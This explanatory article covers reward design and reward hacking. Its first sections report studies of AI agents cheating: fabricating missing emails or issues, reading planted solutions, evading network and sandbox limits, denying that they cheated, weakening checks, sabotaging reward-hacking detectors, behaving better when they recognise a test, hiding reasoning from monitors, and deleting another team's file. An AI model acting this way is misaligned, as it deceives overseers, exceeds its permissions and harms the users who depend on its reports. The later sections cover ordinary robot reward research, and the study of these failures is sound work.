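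### Impossible tasks on a screen

Screen agents can go wrong in a similar way when a task can't be done as the user asked. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic edited the software so that the requested route was impossible. For example, the user might ask the agent to forward an email that doesn't exist. The agent should tell the user and ask what to do next, but it may instead write the missing email itself and forward that. When asked to tag an issue that was missing from a software project's list, Mythos Preview sometimes created the issue and then tagged it.

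Many checkers of the kind used in OSWorld and WebArena would pass these attempts. For example, a program may check whether the project now contains an issue with the right tag, but not where the issue came from. Training with such a checker would reward the agent for making things up.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did this substantially less often than earlier Claude models and responded better to instructions against it. The system card gives the rates only in a chart. *Reward Hacking*, a web page of notes on the system card, reads them as follows:

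| Model | Neutral instructions | Instructions that discourage the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

If this reading is right, the warning did nothing to help the older model and may even have made it worse.

The same notes summarise Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand records from Mythos Preview's training. In about 0.2% of attempts, the model got around a block by gaining more access than the task allowed, for example by reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface. In about 0.05% it tried to get past limits on network access, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. Training runs contain so many attempts that even 0.01% can give the algorithm plenty of examples to reinforce.

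### Shortcuts planted on purpose

People or model judges usually decide whether an agent cheated, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on them by planting a shortcut, a method that *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced for text games. It takes 89 tasks in which an agent works by typing commands and adds a folder with the reference solution and the tests. A monitoring program records whether the agent opens any of these files.

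The table shows how often five models did so under increasingly specific instructions:

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | There may be a leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
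| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a designer can ask for honest work but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. That general request roughly halved the cheating rate for four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often when given it. In one attempt, it reasoned back and forth about what "hacking" meant and concluded that copying the reference solution was legitimate problem-solving.

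A prohibition in words is also a rule, and it can have gaps too. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the folder, it reasoned in one attempt that running the files there might still be allowed.

Roth and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they count only the planted shortcuts. The first column may overstate dishonesty, however. The note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, and the monitor flagged every access, even when the agent disclosed it. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 stated that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it, which a user might be quite happy with.

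In half of the attempts where agents took the shortcut, they first did so in the first quarter of the attempt, so it wasn't mainly a last resort after legitimate approaches had failed. They still took it more often on harder tasks.

### How often do current agents cheat?

How often the same models cheat varies widely between tests. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating, and the four models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted shortcuts and least often on ImpossibleBench.

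Rogero's September 2026 review finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. A report from the software company Cursor found that they generally do cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except for Claude models, while SpecBench, a test of long programming tasks, found the opposite. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to a cybersecurity test. Before that, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal system. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed, then repaired the weaknesses and continued training.

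The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Newer results look much better for some developers. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and launched its results publicly at the start of December 2026. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports from the same test:

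| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Rates also fell substantially between versions, for instance from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. With 25 scenarios, the estimates are quite uncertain, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also cover behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

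Low cheating rates in tests could partly be due to models recognising that they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line might have worked as a hint to behave well, much as Roth and colleagues' general warning did. But a model that recognises a test without a hint could behave just as well there and worse in ordinary use. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, compared with the 4.1% that both scored with Gray Swan.

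Anthropic's own audits also point to this problem. According to figures cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity suggested in 43% of audit transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse.

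Records of ordinary use avoid some of this difficulty. Rogero describes how the research organisation Transluce studied real programming sessions and found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work. Transluce judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of the sessions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, rather than from robots or agents that click through ordinary software.

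### What reduces it?

The most direct remedy is to close the gap by adding the missing condition to the rule or removing the shortcut from the environment. Rogero finds general agreement that this reduces reward hacking, but more capable agents also find more gaps. When the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

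Developers can also have another model monitor the agent's written reasoning and flag attempts that discuss cheating. This works while the agent reasons openly. But if training also penalises the agent for what the monitor finds, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the agent can learn to exploit its gaps by hiding its reasoning while still cheating.

Another approach accepts some cheating and tries to limit what the model learns from it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught an Anthropic model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved worse elsewhere. In 12% of attempts at one test, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. Further training on human preferences restored good behaviour in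 chats but not in more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, worked better. The model kept cheating there, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, perhaps because it no longer learned to associate cheating with disobedience. Rogero cautions that nobody fully understands why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it.

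Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. After seeing a cheat that the checker had accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. These agents copied what they read and had no further training, so correcting the reward wouldn't have stopped them. A designer would probably have to delete the cheat from the shared record as well.

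## Why is the reward rewritten for each task, and can a model write it?

Fixing a faulty reward usually helps with only one task. For example, requiring a red Lego brick to be upright fixes a stacking reward but doesn't help with a boat race. Most of a hand-written reward is just as specific to its task, so a designer who wants a robot to do fifty things may have to write and test fifty rewards.

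A reward is rewritten for each task because its terms refer to that task's objects. The terms in ManiSkill's cube reward, for example, all refer to a cube and its target. For opening a drawer, a designer would need other variables, such as the handle's position and how far the drawer has slid. Zhang, Yi and colleagues note in *RoboStep* (2026) that a rule for cloth or liquids can be hard to write even with a simulator's record of every particle.

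The constants also suit only one scene. The cube reward rises by 0.46 as the gripper covers the last 10 cm to the cube, but by less than 0.0002 over the first 10 cm if the gripper starts a metre away.

A reward can also suit one learning algorithm and not another. For instance, the sparse reward for Plappert and colleagues' simulated arms worked best only with hindsight replay. Changing the task, the room or the algorithm can be a reason to rewrite the reward.

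### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward weights. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues, 2023) studies this practice. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures showing that 92% of practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89% report that their rewards are suboptimal.

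Booth and colleagues tested reward functions on the grid with food and water that Singh and colleagues had used. They found that a reward that worked well with one learning algorithm or setting could work badly with another. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. When they watched experts design rewards for the grid, the experts overfit their rewards too. Overfitting makes some comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward may have been tuned for one of them.

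The experts made a second mistake. They tended to rate how good each situation was, although training maximises the total over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each rating looks reasonable. Now suppose that thirst returns ten steps after a drink, drinking takes one step, and the food is five steps from the water:

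| Plan | Reward per cycle | Steps per cycle | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay by the water and never eat | 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 | 11 | 0.36 |
| Walk to the food, eat until thirsty, walk back and drink | 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 − 6 = 1.5 | 16 | 0.09 |

The agent that never eats scores four times as much, although eating was the whole purpose.

Knox and colleagues (2023) looked for mistakes like this in published research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* sets out eight sanity checks that a designer can mostly do on paper. One of them asks how much risk of a crash the reward would accept. It compares a successful trip, a crash and staying parked, and finds the chance of success *p* at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

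$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip, a crash scores −100 and staying parked scores 0. Then *p* is 100/110, or 0.91. Driving still scores better on average than staying parked if the car crashes on one trip in twelve, or about once for every 110 km of successful driving, so a penalty of 100 is weaker than it may look. Most of the published rewards that Knox and colleagues could check would also favour driving at crash rates far above their estimate for drunk teenage drivers.

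### Treating a written reward as evidence

If a reward is reliable only in the situations its author had in mind, an agent could treat it that way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes this. The agent assumes that the designer chose a written reward *R̃* because it led to good behaviour in the original environment *M̃*, and works backwards to the true reward *R*\*:

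$$P(\tilde{R} \mid R^{*}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, J_{R^{*}}(\tilde{\pi})\big)$$

Here *π̃* is the behaviour that the written reward produces in the original environment, and *J* is how well that behaviour does on the true reward. The number β sets how reliably the designer picks a good reward.

Suppose the box-pushing robot's original room had a tiled area on the direct route to the mark. The designer could have written a reward that ignores tiles or one that penalises crossing them. Delivering the box is worth 1, going round the tiles subtracts 0.1, and crossing them subtracts 5 if they are fragile. With β = 1, a designer with fragile tiles would choose the reward that ignores them 0.7% of the time, compared with 52% for a designer with sturdy tiles. If the robot starts out thinking fragile and sturdy tiles are equally likely, then sees that its reward ignores them, the probability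 that they are fragile falls to 1.4%.

Now the robot moves to a room with a rug. The original room had no rug, so the designer had no reason to mention one whether or not the robot should avoid it, and both possibilities remain equally likely. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward therefore stays on the tiles and goes around the rug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a small grid world whose designer had not thought of lava. An agent that took the reward literally crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it.

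The method also makes a robot avoid harmless new things, which could be most of what it encounters in an unfamiliar house. It reduces the damage from using a reward outside its original setting, but someone still has to write a reward for the new setting.

### A language model writes the code

A reward function is a short program, and language models write programs. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automated the designer's trial and error:

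1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A training algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
3. A separate measure of success, which a person has supplied, picks out the best policy and its reward.
4. GPT-4 receives statistics on how each term of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Five rounds mean training 80 policies. On 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts 83% of the time.

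*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Eureka's search as greedy because each round builds only on the best reward from the round before. RF-Agent stores in a tree every reward it has tried, so it can return to an earlier branch, combine terms from several good rewards or prompt for a structurally different one. On 17 control tasks, it outperformed earlier methods in which language models write the reward.

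A better search doesn't help if the feedback doesn't show what the robot did wrong. Eureka's statistics show how large each reward term was and how often the robot succeeded, but a humanoid that throws a package to its destination can have much the same numbers as one that pushes it there. Lee and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model. Their Reward Design Agent first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and putting both hands on it. After each round of training, the model uses videos of the policies to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. The agent then revises the subtasks and the reward code.

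On 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, the gains over Eureka were small. For the alignment score in the table, another vision-language model rated how well the robot's behaviour fits the instruction.

| Reward | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Hand-written, success only | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The comparison with people is a little unfair. The hand-written rewards came with the benchmark, while both automated methods searched over many candidates for each task and tested each one with the same algorithm used in the final comparison. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that this could explain part of the gap.

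The two automated methods differed more on four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. The Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for alignment, Eureka 0.47 and hand-written rewards 0.25. Success was lower for all three, at 0.42 for the Reward Design Agent, slightly higher for Eureka and 0.08 for the hand-written rewards. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw a package it was supposed to push.

The Reward Design Agent also got the package task wrong at first. Its humanoid pushed the box to the goal by leaning on it with its torso, which counted as a complete success but scored only 0.30 for alignment. The model detected from the videos that the hands were barely touching the box, so it multiplied the reward for forward movement by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If one hand scores 0.9 for contact and the other 0.1, this cuts the reward to a tenth, whereas multiplying by their average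 would only halve it. Further revisions raised alignment to 0.68.

In tests on this task and on plugging in a charger, most of the improvement in alignment came from analyzing the videos. Lee and colleagues reached an alignment score of 0.35 by using Eureka and continuing from the best earlier policy. Adding video analysis raised the score to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks added only 0.02 more, but it also raised success from 0.83 to 1.

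### Who checks the checker?

GPT-5 guided the Reward Design Agent's search, and GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, graded the results. If both models tend to misjudge the same thing, such as whether a hand is touching a box or only close to it, the search will favour policies that exploit the mistake and the grades won't reveal it. Eureka never received this kind of feedback, so the comparison between the two systems partly measures the benefit of having a judge similar to the final one.

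Sadikoglu and colleagues evaluated ROOT, another system that revises reward code after a model has watched the videos, using a model-based alignment score and human comparisons. The score rose from 3.56 to 4.14 out of 5. People who compared pairs of videos preferred ROOT's results 51% to 63% of the time, so its advantage was very slight in some comparisons.

They also measured gaits directly from the simulator's record of foot contacts and speeds. For a four-legged robot told to canter, ROOT scored 70.5% and Eureka 0.8%. Their scores for trotting were much closer, at 86.8% and 79.6%. Text2Reward beat ROOT at making another robot walk sideways like a crab, by 65.2% to 47.7%, even though ROOT did much better on the model-based score for that task. The two measures don't cover exactly the same qualities, but their disagreement is a reason to use both.

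### When the generated reward fails

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes in rewards written by a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of its tasks are in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent has to find keys, open doors and reach a goal.

One common mistake was to reward an action the agent could repeat indefinitely. In one case, the generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so a hundred steps earned 2 points, while MiniGrid's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Another common mistake was using the simulator's interface incorrectly, for instance by mixing up the codes for the agent's actions.

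Wang and colleagues then had the model revise its rewards after short training runs. If the shaped reward was high but the agent rarely succeeded, a program warned the model that it might be paying for the wrong thing. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

| Task | Original reward only | One attempt at a reward | With revisions | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
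| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped a lot on the first two tasks, which have clear intermediate steps. On the other two, agents did best with no extra reward. The average for one attempt on DoorKey is misleading because success varied greatly between runs. Most of this variation came from which reward the model wrote, so training on a single generated reward function is quite risky.

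It is less clear that the automatic diagnosis caused the improvement. Success on KeyCorridor was 11.5% when the model was given only the success rate and average reward, and 70.7% when it was also given a fixed list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of its own reward. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the one-attempt version the same list and a complete description of the interface. Across three language models and two tasks, revision made no statistically significant difference in any of the six cases after correction for multiple comparisons. A good first prompt may provide much of the benefit with less computation.

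Most of the computation goes into training. The Reward Design Agent uses a billion simulated steps to find a reward for one ManiSkill task, with four candidates in each of five rounds and 50 million steps per candidate. Fewer candidates would require less training, but on the two tasks where Lee and colleagues varied the number, success fell from 1 with eight candidates per round to 0.51 with two and 0.20 with one.

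### Writing tests instead of weights

Much of the tuning in a hand-written reward goes into weights, which decide how much of one objective the agent should give up for another. *Walker-Run*, a standard simulated task, asks a two-legged robot to run fast while staying upright and tall. Its usual reward combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{3\,s_{\text{height}} + s_{\text{upright}}}{4} \times \frac{5\,s_{\text{speed}} + 1}{6}$$

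A robot that crouches a little, with a height score of 0.8 and full marks otherwise, gets 0.85, while one that stands at full height and has a speed score of 0.8 gets 0.83. The formula therefore rewards the crouch more, whether or not its author considered that choice.

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) replaces the weights with tests of a whole attempt. *Pass-fail tests* define success, which here requires the cosine of the torso's angle to be at least 0.9, the torso's height to be above 1.2 and the speed to be at least 8. *Indicative tests* measure the same quantities numerically to guide learning before the robot can pass.

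The training program compares attempts in pairs and ranks the one that passes more tests higher. If they tie, the program compares them on one test at a time, starting with the test that attempts have passed least often. If they still tie, it compares the indicative measurements, starting with those that have improved least. Two attempts that pass every test count as equally good, so the robot gains nothing by sacrificing height for even more speed. A neural network learns from these comparisons to score whole attempts, and a second network divides each score among the attempt's steps to give an ordinary reward.

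On Walker-Run, a robot trained on the usual reward stayed upright but didn't stand tall enough. The robot trained with the test-driven method ran as fast and met both posture requirements, although it moved less steadily. Across the tasks tested, Yu and colleagues' method matched or beat the hand-written rewards with one training algorithm, but fell well short of them on some tasks with another.

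The tests are easier to write than the formula, because a designer can choose a minimum height without deciding how to weigh height against speed. But they are just as specific to the task, so a minimum torso height of 1.2 would not help teach a robot to swim.

### One reward model for many tasks

A learned reward model could remove the need to rewrite the reward for each task if it could watch any robot attempt any instruction and score the result. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to do this for real robots, scoring each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

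Large collections of robot videos consist mainly of successful demonstrations, and a judge that has seen only successes may not learn to recognise failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues created artificial failures from successful videos by changing the instructions or cutting the videos short before the robot had finished. For example, they changed the instruction for a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot to putting the pepper on a shelf, so the video showed only partial progress. Training with these artificial failures reduced the smaller model's average error from 1.45 to 0.85 points on the five-point scale.

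The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But its accuracy depended heavily on the robot. On videos of one two-armed robot, its average error was 1.39, so it could easily mistake a near-success for an attempt that made little progress.

The more important test is whether a robot can learn from the scores. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a real arm on two tasks that the reward models had not seen, and measured success over 20 attempts:

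| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward did well here without anyone having to write a rule about monkeys or drawers. The robot still learned more from a person's verdicts, at least on the first task.

The tasks were short, and the Gemini model dates from 2025. *FailBench* (Navasardyan and colleagues, 2026) compared a broader set of judges: six general-purpose vision-language models, two trained for robot work and five built to detect failures. The 0.77 that Li and colleagues cite for the best judge is the average of the shares of successes and of failures that it recognises, so a judge can't score well by always guessing the more common answer.

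Suppose that judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Then *J*, which measures how much of the correct signal survives random errors, is 1 − 0.23 − 0.23 = 0.54, about the same as for AgentRewardBench's rules. But if a beginner robot succeeds in only 5 of 100 attempts, the judge passes about 4 of the successes and 22 of the failures, so about 85% of the rewarded attempts are failures.

Specialised training doesn't automatically solve this. *Guardian* (2025) reports that failure detectors trained only on simulated failures did not transfer well to real robots.

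### Learning the reward from the robot's own attempts

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on attempts by the robot that will use it. Each attempt needs only a final label of success or failure. The model, eVTA₀, learns to predict the probability of success at every earlier moment by making each prediction agree with the one a step later. It resembles the critic in π\*₀.₆, which predicts how many steps remain.

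The reward at each step is the predicted probability minus 1. Without the subtraction, a robot with an even chance of success would earn 0.5 for every step it waited. With it, waiting costs 0.5 per step. (If failure ended the attempt early, this could make failing quickly attractive, a problem that π\*₀.₆ avoids with a large penalty.)

As the robot improves, it behaves in ways that weren't in the reward model's training data, so Wu and colleagues kept retraining the reward model on new attempts. On real robots, overall success rose by 20 to 26 percentage points. In unfamiliar conditions it rose by about 35 points, 15 to 20 more than with an unchanged reward model. The reward model needs no demonstrations of the task, but someone or something still has to label the outcomes.

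### Rules for movement, a model for judgement

Rules and learned judges can also divide the work. In RoboStep, GPT-5.5 breaks a task into steps and writes a dense rule-based reward for each, such as moving the gripper closer to a handle. A smaller vision-language model looks at camera images and decides only whether the current step is complete. If so, the program pays a one-off bonus and switches to the next step's reward. Zhang, Yi and colleagues trained robots from scratch on 75 simulated tasks and compared this arrangement with several others:

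| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with rules to detect completed steps | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, with a model to detect completed steps | 49.0% |
| Best model that scores overall progress | 11.8% |
| Success only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward as the progress score | 8.1% |

RoboReward's poor result here is consistent with its success on the real arm. That arm started with a policy that had been trained on demonstrations and already succeeded occasionally, and it needed a score only at the end of each attempt. A robot that starts from random movements also needs feedback during each attempt, which rules based on exact distances can provide.

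Combining rules with a model did worse on average than using rules alone. Success fell from 28.3% to 16.5% on tasks requiring precision, but rose from 39.5% to 51.9% on tasks with liquids. It makes sense to use a camera and a model where the rule is hard to write, and to keep the rule where a simulator can measure the result.

The model also does more harm when it wrongly accepts a step than when it wrongly rejects one. In a test with artificial errors on several tasks, the success rate was 94% when step detection was perfect. Rejecting 30% of completed steps lowered it to 66%, while accepting 30% of incomplete ones lowered it to 21.8%. After a wrong rejection, the robot can stay where it is and the program can check again, but after a wrong acceptance, the program gives the bonus and starts rewarding the next step before the robot is ready for it.

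For the same reason, checking more often can make results worse. If the model wrongly accepts an incomplete step 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, 20 checks give it a 64% chance of at least one false acceptance. On one group of tasks, the success rate rose from 12.7% to 31.4% when the program checked every 128 time steps instead of every 16.

Models that answer questions about images also need learned scores for qualities that a rule can't check, such as helpfulness. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a general reward model on 2.8 million pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training a vision-language model with this reward improved its perception, reasoning and conversation. However, none of the more than ten datasets tested did much to improve the reward model's judgement of computer code, and the paper concluded that specialised tasks need their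 own data. A designer who switches to a learned reward may therefore have to collect new examples for a specialised task instead of rewriting a formula.

### What a person still has to supply

None of these methods works from a task's name alone. For a new task, someone has to provide at least the following:

| Method | What it needs from a person |
|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A reward for a familiar setting, and a list of features that might matter elsewhere |
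| Eureka | A task description, a simulator and a measure of success |
| Reward Design Agent | A simulator and an instruction that covers how to do the task as well as the result |
| Test-driven learning | The quantities to measure and a threshold for each |
| RoboReward | An instruction, and enough human checks to know whether the scores are reliable for this robot |
| eVTA₀ | A success or failure label for each training attempt |
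| RoboStep | A task description, access to the simulator's measurements and some settings for each benchmark or task |

The instruction can matter as much as the code. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. For the package task, they told the humanoid to walk to the package, stand behind it, "maintain contact" and push it to the goal. The model could identify throwing as a violation because the instruction required contact. If they had written only "move the package to the goal", throwing it would have followed the instruction, and someone would still have had to notice that the package might break.

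## Does what an agent learns from one reward carry over to new tasks?

A reward for opening drawers can't train a robot to fold shirts, but a robot trained on it may still learn something that helps with shirts, such as how to grip. Whether the policy carries over is therefore a separate question from whether the reward code does. To study the first question, researchers train a policy with a fixed reward and test it on something the training didn't include.

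Some models improve on tests that have little in common with their training, while others earn nearly perfect reward without learning much of the skill their designers intended.

### From Snake to Atari and geometry

Xie and colleagues trained ViGaL on Snake and Rotation with a simple right-or-wrong reward, then had it play seven Atari games that it had never trained on. These are the scores over 1,000 steps:

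| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 670 | 1,370 |
| Alien | 450 | 540 |
| Space Invaders | 85 | 280 |
| Seaquest | 60 | 80 |
| Frogger | 5 | 7 |
| Breakout | 9 | 0 |
| Pong | −26 | −26 |
| Total | 1,253 | 2,251 |

The total score rose by 80%, but it adds up games scored on very different scales. Ms. Pac-Man accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points, which a player can earn by eating two ghosts and ten pellets. The model got worse at Breakout and lost at Pong as badly as before.

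The reasoning benchmarks are better evidence, because they contain hundreds or thousands of questions:

| Test | Before training | After training on both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| CLEVR+ (arithmetic about scenes of 3D objects) | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| University-level questions in several subjects | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| General vision tests | 72.4% | 72.2% |

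What the model learned seems to depend on the game it trained on. Snake, which takes place on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths.

The gain on CLEVR+ is less remarkable than it looks. Six other groups trained the same starting model on various sets of reasoning problems, and their versions scored between 65% and 83%. The starting model probably had much of this ability already, and many kinds of training bring it out.

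### Is reinforcement learning better at this than imitation?

Xie and colleagues also trained the starting model to imitate correct answers to the same Snake questions. This lowered its average score on mathematics, geometry and CLEVR+ from 49.1% to 47.2%, while reinforcement learning on Snake raised it to 62.3%.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had made this contrast well known a few months earlier in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training by imitation. They used a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, a model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests changed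 only what the model saw, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities.

Both methods started from the same partly trained model and used the same amount of computation. For navigation with new directions, the figures are the share of correct steps:

| Change in the test | Start | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
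| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New directions, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New directions, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score in every row, and imitation lowered it. The model trained by imitation scored 1.3%, far below what guessing between left and right would score, so it was probably still answering with compass directions.

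The gains under new card values were small, though, and depended on letting the model submit an answer, read the checker's response and try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed ten rounds of this, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new values by about 6 points, compared with only half a point for a single round. Reinforcement learning also failed when the model hadn't first been trained by imitation, because the model rambled and the checker couldn't find an answer to reward. After too much imitation, the model stuck to the old rule, and further training didn't fix this.

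Later work suggests that imitation did badly partly because of its training examples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' examples contained no long written reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the failure to prompts that always had the same wording. In that paper's tests, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning when the training examples had varied prompts and written reasoning.

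The amount of data also matters. A model trained by reinforcement learning makes a huge number of attempts, so it learns from far more material than a typical set of demonstrations contains. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of data for two families of Qwen language models. Imitation generalised much better when it had as many correct attempts to learn from as reinforcement learning did. It generalised as well as reinforcement learning when the total number of attempts also matched, and better still when the examples came from a careful mix of sources.

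### Robots that recover from mistakes

Imitation has a further disadvantage, because good demonstrations rarely show what to do after a mistake. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained the robot model OpenVLA in simulation to put an object on a plate. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, and using more than that didn't help. The other used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Training varied the object, the look of the table and where things were placed.

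The last two columns below show how much of its normal success rate each version kept when conditions changed:

| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Kept by imitation | Kept by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
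| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New starting position of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

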